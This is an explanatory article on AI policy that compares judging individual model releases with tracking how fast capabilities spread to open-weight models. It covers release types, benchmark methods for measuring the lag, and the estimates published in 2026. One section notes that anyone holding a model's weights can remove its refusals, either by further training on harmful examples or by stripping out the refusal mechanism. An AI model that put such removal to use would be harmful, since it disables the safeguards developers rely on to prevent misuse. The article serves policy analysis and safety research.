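# Tracking How Fast AI Capabilities Spread Instead of Assessing Models One by One

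## What is the difference between judging a release and tracking a capability's spread?

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability, such as writing working software or finding security holes in it, from the first artificial intelligence (AI) model that has it to cheaper models and models that anyone can download. It has become a problem for AI policy because most rules for advanced AI deal with one model at a time. Somebody tests a new model, or a law covers it because its training used more than a set amount of computation, and any measures that follow apply only to that model. Months later, the same ability appears in a different model, often from a company in a different country, and the process starts again. Several research groups and government institutes have begun to measure the spread itself, and a rule could in principle use that measurement instead.

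### Closed and open-weight releases

A model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer sets the weights through training, a computation that costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models. Releasing a model means giving people outside the company some way to use it.

Releases differ in how much access they give people outside the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the options as a scale. At one end, the developer keeps the model entirely in-house. Further along, people can use it through an app, then call it from their own programs, then adjust it for their own purposes ("fine-tune" it), all on servers the developer controls. Beyond that, the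 developer posts the weights for download, sometimes with the training code and data.

The break in the scale comes where a developer releases the model's weights. People can use a closed model only through its developer's own service or partners, while anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-5 is closed; DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are open-weight. People often call open-weight models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues point out that most don't meet that definition because their developers keep the training code and data private.

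The frontier is the highest capability level that any publicly available model has reached by a given date, and closed models usually set it. In October 2026, the top eight models on the leaderboard run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis were all closed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's digest of an MIT Technology Review article.

Companies and users still have good reasons to want open weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several: a hospital or bank could run such a model without sending data to the company that made it, users pay only for computing, and no provider can change or retire the model they rely on. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is impossible without the weights. Fine-tuning also lets people adapt a model to a minority language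 or a specialised job its developer never considered. Developers may have commercial motives for releasing weights too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that giving a model away can raise demand for a company's other products.

### Why nobody can take weights back

Safeguards, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans, keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. Most of them depend on the model running on the developer's own machines. Anthropic, for example, screens questions to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and can shut down accounts. A host can also limit how fast anyone uses the model, repair a failed safeguard, or withdraw the model altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over any copy that someone downloads.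 The new owner can retrain the copy, connect it to tools, compress it to run on cheaper hardware and pass it on without the developer knowing.

Refusals are slightly different because they come from training and so travel with the file. But anyone with the weights can remove them by training the model a little further on harmful examples or by stripping out the part that produces refusals. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something harmless, and standard tests often failed to detect this.

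Open-weight models can't be fully recalled either. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual misusers, but copies already on private disks remain. When somebody finds a flaw in a closed model, the host can fix it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Licences are even less effective. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbade military use, but according to Özcan and colleagues, reports of Chinese military use appeared anyway.

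Engineers may yet make the safeguards on released models harder to remove. One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that later users have less to unlock. Bengio and colleagues report that this can stop harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Developers still could not recall copies that people have already downloaded.

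### Four things a rule can attach to

A rule for advanced AI can apply to a release, a training run, a developer, or the trend in how fast a capability becomes widely available.

Under release-by-release assessment, a developer must submit each model for testing and judgment before or after its release. A government institute or the company's own staff may do the judging, and a bad result can lead to stronger safeguards, narrower access or no release. Many companies already commit to this through voluntary safety policies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these policies as nested if-then commitments, in which a company takes steps it wrote down in advance if tests show that a model has passed a danger threshold. To illustrate a high threshold, Zhang cites Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public because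 of its hacking ability.

A rule on training runs applies above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Whoever trains the model must keep count and take on legal duties once the count passes the threshold. The rule is attractive because it can be applied before anyone knows what the model can do.

A rule on developers gives a company ongoing duties, whatever model it is working on. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers of frontier models to disclose to the public and the state how they govern themselves and reduce risks, even in a year when they release nothing.

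A rule on the trend differs from the others because no one owns a trend. A public body has to measure how long capabilities take to move from closed models to downloadable ones. The people exposed to those capabilities, such as software vendors and network operators, then have to prepare in the time that remains. AISI describes this interval as time for defenders who can already use the best closed systems to prepare.

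### One model, two sets of questions

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, offered its GLM-5.2 model to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026. On 16 June it published the full weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model and lists no forbidden uses. The 1.51-terabyte download was too big for an ordinary computer, but a cloud company could handle it. On 17 June, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported that one marketplace already listed the model from nine providers (*GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, 2026).

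Judging a release means finding out what one model can do and how well it refuses dangerous requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Staff downloaded the public weights, ran the model on their own servers, and tested its skill at software, science, mathematics and hacking. They also checked which dangerous requests it would refuse, with mixed results. The assessment is dated 8 July, 22 days after the weights became public, so its findings could inform people who might use GLM-5.2 or have to defend against it, but could no longer affect whether it was released.

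Someone tracking diffusion looks at the same model and asks which closed model had this ability first, and how long ago. For general ability, CAISI's answer was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, about six months earlier; for hacking, it was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach the same level. CAISI got both kinds of answer from largely the same tests, so the two approaches don't necessarily compete for data or staff. They differ in what they compare a score with and what they use it for. Epoch AI, a research organisation that does a lot of this tracking, doesn't judge whether a model should have been released. Its *Open-weight models* page has a running series of dated findings on how far downloadable models trail, for tasks as different as hacking and assembling IKEA furniture.

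Tracking also means watching which models people will be able to download next, and in this case new ones came quickly. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. On the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, the company says it started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from further training. It also says that hacking ability grew faster than it had expected, and that scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled.

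GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 belong to one model family, a group of models that share a developer and a lineage, including smaller, fine-tuned and distilled versions (a distilled model is trained on another model's outputs). Families make it harder to judge a single release. The July findings on GLM-5.2 describe a model that Z.ai had improved on within about two months, and outsiders can produce further relatives at any time, since Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, recommends software for fine-tuning. Someone tracking a capability's spread can plot GLM-5.3 as the next point on the curve.

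Tracking a capability's spread has limits too. A curve describes the past, and AISI cautions that GLM-5.2's results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. A network operator also cannot learn from the length of a lag how GLM-5.2 responds when someone asks it for help with an attack.

### The dispute

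People who want rules to apply at release start from responsibility. Before a model's weights are released, a regulator can identify the one company making the decision. Afterwards, thousands of strangers have copies, and Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should answer for the harm when one of them has modified the model. Zhang reasons that since a release is irreversible, the steps before it have to be right. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* goes further and argues that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable class of systems at all. Companies sometimes hesitate before a release, which suggests that pressure at that stage can work. OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in July 2025, citing safety. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

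The opposing view is that stopping one release matters little if someone else releases an equivalent months later. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can judge a model too dangerous to open while another freely publishes something similar after minimal evaluation. Their example is from 2025, when Anthropic flagged its closed Opus 4 as potentially risky for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's downloadable R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. They admit the example is imperfect because those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese and concludes that the United States should build safer ones of its own.

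Whether to judge releases or track a capability's spread is a somewhat different question from whether open models are good or bad. Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia usually disagree on the second question, but in July 2026 both opposed blanket bans, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic was still warning that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download it.

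GLM-5.2 gives a rough idea of what stopping a single release would achieve. The day after it came out, it scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's combined index, while the next-best open-weight models scored 44, so nothing equivalent was available to download. Kimi K3's weights were due on 27 July. If Kimi K3 was at least as good, holding back GLM-5.2 would have delayed the availability of an equivalent model by about six weeks. That delay seems short, but if it justified releasing GLM-5.2, the same reasoning would justify a release by Moonshot in July and another by Z.ai in August. Bengio and colleagues warn that each release may add an acceptable amount of risk to what is already out there while the total rises substantially.

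So each side is relying on a guess about a handful of companies. A capability spreads partly through their decisions, so a rule that reached all of them would slow the spread by judging releases. But GLM-5.2 came from Beijing, and the next three models on that index were also Chinese, so much depends on the Chinese government. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues already considered it an open question whether the government would keep tolerating open releases, given its strategic interests.

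## How is the lag between closed and open-weight models measured?

CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the closed frontier in general ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026, on GitHub) put it 3.4 months behind, using scores from the day after the weights came out. Those scores matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, from March, while CAISI had matched it with the older GPT-5.2. Both estimates use much the same procedure but different tests.

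### From scores to months

Every model gets a score on a single scale, so that a 2024 model and a 2026 model can go on the same chart. Each score is plotted against the day the public could first use the model. A line tracking the best score so far among closed models looks like a staircase, rising whenever a closed model beats all earlier ones and staying flat in between. A second staircase tracks open-weight models. An open-weight model's lag is the number of days it came out after the first closed model that scored at least as high.

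The measured lag depends on which release date is used. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, dates open-weight models from the day their weights became public. A developer may have been selling access to the model before then, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. A wait like the two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out is a noticeable share of a lag of three or four months.

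The same chart also shows the score gap, which is the vertical distance between the best closed and best open-weight models on a given day. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, and the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the score gap was nine points while the lag was 3.4 months. A new, higher-scoring closed model widens the score gap the day it comes out, but it doesn't change the lag, because the date in March when a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's level stays the same.

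Researchers can convert a gap in test scores into months of progress or into a difference in the length of tasks that models can finish. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between closed and open-weight models in the first five months of 2026. Epoch AI also reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. METR, a research organisation, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, counted in the time a person would need. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI noticed that 5 extra points corresponded to roughly a doubling of that length. If the relationship still holds, an 8-point gap means that the best closed model can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight one.

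A lag can be measured separately on each benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), without putting all the models on one scale. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong by the team behind the coding benchmark WeirdML, sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or about 4.3 months. Raschka, using a combined index, found the same lag for R1.

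This method avoids a lot of statistics, but it works only if every important model has been tested on every benchmark, and most benchmarks have gaps. For each threshold, the WeirdML team had to decide whether an untested model would probably have reached it first. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make these judgments, then overruled it where they thought it had excluded too much data. About 110 data points from 17 benchmarks remained.

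### Comparing models that took different tests

The results are missing because benchmarks quickly become too easy for the best models. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark saturates within one to three years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and their scores bunch together at the top. Researchers then move on to a harder test, which nobody runs on every old model. Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in its main index between versions, so Raschka used the company's Progress Index, which it built for comparisons over time.

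Exam boards have a similar problem when candidates sit different papers in different years. Their solution is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate how able each candidate is and how hard each question is at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to AI, treating a whole benchmark as one question and the percentage score as the answer. Their formula, which also underlies the ECI, is:

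expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's discrimination, which sets how steeply scores rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73% and a model one unit below it 27%. With a discrimination of 2, the same two models should score 88% and 12%.

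High discrimination can limit the range of models a test covers. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to differences between models near that level and useless for other models. Spreading out the difficulty lets a test cover more models, but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

Models evaluated on more than one test link the tests together. In Epoch's data, a version of GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of school competition problems, and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. The framework gives each model a single ability, so it attributes the whole difference to the tests and assigns FrontierMath a higher difficulty. Suppose model A was evaluated only on the competition problems and model B only on FrontierMath. Each score places a model relative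 to its own test, and GPT-5 mini's two scores give the distance between the tests, so A and B can be compared even though they answered no questions in common. With hundreds of overlapping results, one odd score matters much less.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is under a fifth of the possible pairs. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then fitted all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together so that the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. The formula doesn't determine the zero point or the size of a unit. For example, adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. They therefore fixed one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.

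The ECI now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scores look a little like IQ scores, but they have no upper limit, and each is meaningful only in comparison with others.

CAISI uses a variant with units borrowed from chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher has ten-to-one odds and should solve it about 91% of the time. The variant uses the same underlying curve. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, covers both item response theory and the Elo system that chess uses. It gives special status to the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, in which every question has the same discrimination, partly because comparisons between two test-takers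 then don't depend on which questions they got. Ho and colleagues let discrimination vary, which fits real benchmarks better but weakens that guarantee.

The bigger simplification is using a single number for ability. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't really capture what a model can do, and that they used one because it was the simplest thing to try. It works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a software test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. An open-weight model that is good at software and poor at everything else could therefore match a closed model's coding ability months before its index score catches up. Partly for this reason, Epoch has separate versions of the index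 for mathematics, software and hacking.

### A worked example

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The model scores 151.60 in the table that Epoch AI published with its May estimate. Its lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high. GPT-5 (150.00, August 2025), GPT-5 Pro (150.21, October) and GPT-5.1 (149.71, 13 November) all fell slightly short. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, was the first to pass 151.60, with a score of 153.45. The lag is therefore 153 days, or five months.

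That lag is imprecise because the record score among closed models rises in large jumps. Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous record by more than three points, so Kimi K2.6 could have scored anywhere from 150.3 to 153.4 and still have had a lag of five months. If it had scored 1.4 points lower, it would have been matched with GPT-5 Pro, for a lag of 195 days. With another 0.2 points off, the match would have been GPT-5 and the lag 256 days.

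The scores are uncertain by more than that. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of the range, GPT-5 is the first closed model to match it, and the lag is over eight months. At the top, there is no lag, because no closed model on the market that day had scored as high. Taken at face value, the interval makes the estimate nearly useless.

It overstates the problem, though, because errors in the index tend to push many models the same way. If a benchmark that inflates the scores of every recent model counted for less, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro would both drop, and their order might not change. Epoch accounts for this with a paired bootstrap. It draws a random sample from its benchmark results, allowing repeats, recalculates the whole index, and checks whether the open-weight model beat the closed one. It repeats this many times, and if the open-weight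 model wins in at least 5% of the versions, Epoch counts the closed model as plausibly matched.

This rule is generous, since an open-weight model can count as having caught up even if it is probably worse than the closed one. It gives an average lag of four months over the first five months of 2026. Epoch got six months from the same data when it required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher. The generous rule is sensible for estimating how early an ability might be available in open-weight models, but the strict one seems better to me for judging which closed model an open-weight one most likely equals.

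### Lag at release and lag today

Moonshot published the weights of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. Raschka calculated that it had matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without any open-weight model beating Kimi. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December, but it scored 323 on the Progress Index against Kimi's 337. Ergo's lag was 175 days at release and 177 two days later.

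So the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it usually drops. On a chart this looks like the teeth of a saw. Epoch's May table has enough scores and dates to follow the teeth through the spring of 2026, using the strict rule that the closed model must have scored at least as high:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Lag on that day | Score gap on that day |
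|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 comes out (open-weight, 148.2) | 173 days | 6.0 points |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro comes out (closed, 157.7) | 210 days | 9.5 points |
| 7 April | GLM-5.1 comes out (open-weight, 149.9) | 243 days | 7.8 points |
| 19 April | Last day before Kimi K2.6 | 255 days | 7.8 points |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 comes out (open-weight, 151.6) | 153 days | 6.1 points |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro comes out (closed, 159.4) | 156 days | 7.8 points |

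The lag can be a crude measure. GLM-5.1 beat Kimi K2.5 by 1.7 points, a real improvement, but the lag didn't shrink because GPT-5 was still the first closed model to have scored as high. GLM-5.1 fell short of GPT-5 by 0.06 points. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.09 points more than OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025. If o3-pro had come out slightly ahead, Kimi K2.5's lag at release would have been 231 days instead of 173. Epoch's scores shift by more than either margin when it adds data and refits the index. For example, OpenAI's o3 has 147.06 in one of its tables and 147.27 in another.

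An average smooths out these changes, and its value depends on which lags it includes. Epoch averages the lag across all days, so a long wait between open-weight releases raises the figure. Averaging the dots on Raschka's chart would include only the lags at release and leave out the waits. For Kimi K3.1 Pro's first month, the daily average is about 78 days, while the lag at release is 64 days.

Which measure matters depends on who is using it. A hospital deciding whether to run an open-weight model wants to know how far behind it would be today. A software vendor that must fix security holes before attackers can download a capable model has only until the release. An average that includes the quiet months afterwards would overstate that time.

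### What makes the lag look too short or too long

Raschka notes that labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and Epoch AI says that leading closed labs sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Leaving these models out makes the lag too short if it is meant to start when an ability first existed. This is a smaller problem for the lag between public releases, which most of the estimates measure.

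Some public models are also missing from the data. Epoch scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and its May table has no score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model released four days after Kimi K2.6. The measured lag is too long if the missing model was the best open-weight model available, and too short if it was the best closed one. METR's coverage has a similar gap. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR has limited staff and may measure a release late or not at all.

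**Leaked answers.** Public benchmark questions can end up in the internet text that developers train on, and developers can also keep adjusting a model until its scores on well-known tests go up. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, which would make the measured lag too short. Consistent with this, the WeirdML team found that the lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see, as on public ones. Leaks can also make the measured lag too long. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and closed models have received the ARC-AGI puzzles through their developers' own services. If that raised the closed models' scores, they crossed the thresholds too early.

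**Poor testing of open-weight models can make the lag look longer than it is.** Getting a model to do its best, which evaluators call elicitation, takes good instructions, enough time to reason and suitable tools. If evaluators do this worse for open-weight models, those models look weaker than they are. *How far behind are open models* describes one way this happens. People who run private benchmarks don't want to send their secret questions to the developer, so they use other companies that host the weights, and those hosts sometimes have unnoticed bugs that make the model worse. This affects private benchmarks most, so part of the difference between public and private tests may come from bad hosting rather than leaked answers. The private figure is probably still closer to the truth, and the WeirdML team speculates that the lag on real work is even longer, since closed developers have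 more business customers to learn from.

The first model to pass a threshold tends to be one that scored above its true ability by luck. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances at a lucky early pass, which makes the lag look longer than it is. The WeirdML team acknowledges this bias but didn't correct for it.

Tests that are too easy make the measured lag too short. When a closed and an open-weight model both score 97%, the open-weight model appears to have caught up, although the closed one might be far better on harder questions. Epoch's method reduces the problem by giving more weight to benchmarks that still separate models. It also gives a model a score for a single field only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. Both steps help only as long as people keep making harder tests.

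METR's experience suggests that tests may not keep up with newer models. Most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger set of tasks and reports that the newest models still failed relatively few of them. With so few failures, METR could only estimate that the longest tasks Claude Opus 4.6 had an even chance of finishing would take a person between 5.3 and 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues would manage to build similar new software tasks that could measure agents properly through the end of 2026. Long tasks are hard to build because confirming that a job takes a person two weeks usually means paying someone to do it.

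Imprecise tests make the lag hard to measure even when scores aren't near the maximum. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that METR's confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though the models came out 15 months apart and the second was plainly better. A test that can't separate those two can't measure a lag of four months. Under Epoch's generous rule, an open-weight model only has to win in 5% of the recalculations, which is easier when scores are less certain, so noisier data shortens the measured lag. If frontier models are getting harder to measure, Epoch's figure could fall without any open-weight developer having caught up.

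An average of completed lags leaves out the levels that open-weight models haven't reached yet. On 3 December 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the Progress Index and no open-weight model had passed 337, so the lags for the levels in between were still unknown. Because quick catch-ups enter the average sooner than slow ones, anyone who uses it to predict how long today's best abilities will stay closed will tend to guess too low.

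The WeirdML team deals with this by dating each lag by the open-weight release. R1's 4.3-month lag behind o1-preview counts toward January 2025, when R1 came out, rather than September 2024, when o1-preview did. Because this method counts only gaps that have already closed, a figure from 2026 can be compared fairly with one from 2024. It measures how old abilities are when open-weight models acquire them, but it doesn't show when those models will reach the level of Claude Fable 5.2. Until one does, the data can supply only a minimum for that lag.

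## How long is the lag, and is it shrinking?

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind closed ones in general ability. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers tested and how they counted. Epoch AI and Raschka each used a single index, while the WeirdML team used 17 separate benchmarks. Three more estimates came out between June and September. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, calculated the lag separately on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article for the research newsletter SemiAnalysis, built a new combined score for each of three periods since 2022. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) based its estimate on METR's data about the length of tasks AI agents can finish.

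| Estimate | Data | What it counts | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Individual benchmarks | Time to match closed models on each test | 6 to 20 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Average over score levels | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | Average over days | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| WeirdML team, 2026 | 17 benchmarks, about 110 data points | Time between closed and open-weight models passing the same threshold | 8 to 10 months on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
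| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Lag of GLM-5.2 just after release | 3.4 months |
| Dborin, June 2026 | 18 Artificial Analysis measures | Average across the measures | Just under 5 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | A new combined score for each period | Time to match the first closed model of the latest period | 4.8 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR task lengths | Fitted lag between open-weight and closed models | 4.4 months |
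| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Lag of several flagship models at release | About 2 to 6 months |

### The fall from a year to three months

In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers thought the lag was about a year, Ben Cottier, who led the work, told TIME. Their main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024, about 16 months after the first version of GPT-4, and matched it. The lag depended heavily on the test. Epoch AI found 6 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 20 months on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Özcan and colleagues give the range in Epoch AI's report as 5 to 22 months.

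By October 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of the lag had fallen to 3.5 months, though its 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 months to 5.3. Most of that drop must come from the change of method. The October figure is an average going back to January 2023, so it covers the same months in which Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of about a year. If the lag had been a year throughout 2023 and 2024, the average would have been around eight months, even with no lag at all in 2025.

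Estimates of the lag for a single model, Llama 3.1 405B, range from zero to 16 months. In 2024, Epoch AI matched it with the first GPT-4, which implies a lag of 16 months. It scores about two points higher than that model on the ECI, and in October 2025 Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time of its release, which implies no lag. Raschka puts it 71 days behind.

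Some of the narrowing was real and happened fast. Shortly before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's o1 led the best downloadable model, Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. R1 came within 2 points of the best closed model on MATH Level 5, according to Epoch AI.

### The estimates for 2026

Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards, who made the May 2026 estimate, concluded that the lag had widened slightly since October (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). I wouldn't put much weight on the widening. Four months is well inside the October interval. The October method also averaged the lag over score levels, while the May method averages it over days, so a long wait between open-weight releases now counts for more. And in October Epoch AI suspected that the latest gap looked larger than it was, because some new open-weight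 models had too few test results to get a score.

The average score gap has hardly changed either, going from 7 points (interval 0 to 14) to 8 (interval 7 to 11). The gap on a single day can be quite different from the average. Mozilla put it at five ECI points on 1 September 2026. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was nine points behind in mid-June and three points behind on 1 September.

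Score gaps on that index are risky to compare over a longer period because the scale changes. In April, Kimi K2.6 scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In June, no open-weight model except GLM-5.2 scored above 44. Kimi K2.6's score had apparently dropped at least ten points although the model had not changed, presumably because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index.

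Mozilla measures the gap in task lengths instead of index points. In its fit to METR's data, the length of task that closed models can finish doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). The ECI gap implied a ratio of about three, so the two methods differ much more on task length than on the lag itself.

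Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That's a reason to check its estimate of the lag, but the estimate is close to Epoch AI's. The underlying data are a bigger weakness. Mozilla assumes that Claude Opus 4.6 can finish tasks about 12 hours long half the time, but METR's interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

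Raschka's range of two to six months is how far behind models were on the day they were released. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The six-month figure comes from Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind but wasn't the best open-weight model when it came out. Among the models he names, those that were the best open-weight model at release were about two to four months behind.

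### Public and private tests

The longest lag estimates for 2026 come from private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. The WeirdML team found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones.

Two possible reasons are contamination, when a model has trained on leaked answers, and tuning to well-known tests. Cloutier and colleagues say tuning is easy because a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark.

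Memorising test answers and practising on similar tasks both raise a model's public score more than they raise its general ability. Memorising answers gives the model no useful skill, but a model that practised on tasks resembling a coding test really is better at that kind of coding, and people who need that skill can use it. Someone worried about misuse should therefore not treat the lag measured on private tests as the true lag for every task.

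Either explanation works only if open-weight developers do more of this than closed ones. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) thinks the leading Chinese labs do focus slightly more on benchmarks, to look as if they are right behind the best closed models. But he also thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to that. Open-weight models are far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, yet do unexpectedly well on many other tests.

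The WeirdML team's data can't show how much of the difference in lag between private and public benchmarks comes from secrecy. All three of its reasoning benchmarks are private, and the lag was clearly longest on those, so the subject could be the cause instead. Hosting bugs and OpenAI's access to FrontierMath may also explain part of the difference. The public set also includes old tests such as MMLU, where many scores come from the developers, who used different settings. A better experiment would be to write new questions on the same subjects as the public tests and give them to every model. If the lag doubled on the new questions, contamination would be the likely cause.

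On both sets of benchmarks, however, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. So public tests may be decent at detecting changes in the lag even if they make it look too short.

Neither set covers much paid work. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle most in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where training data is harder to get and good tests are rare. Mozilla's figures, most of which come from the developers, fit that view. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for OpenAI's closed model Sol, but it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work. Under the standard Elo formula, that gap means Claude Fable 5 would win about 63% of comparisons. When models had to find several facts in a very long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

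A combined score can hide such differences. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their own daily work, even though Kimi K3 may beat it on their combined score for 2026. Hacking also has its own lag, which Barry puts at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

### Does each period need its own tests?

Cloutier and colleagues argue against drawing one continuous line from 2022 to 2026, because no single benchmark works for the whole period. The models of 2026 score near the maximum on tests from 2023, and newer tests that can measure them are far too hard for the models of 2023. Lambert makes a similar point and thinks the focus of testing shifts every 12 to 18 months.

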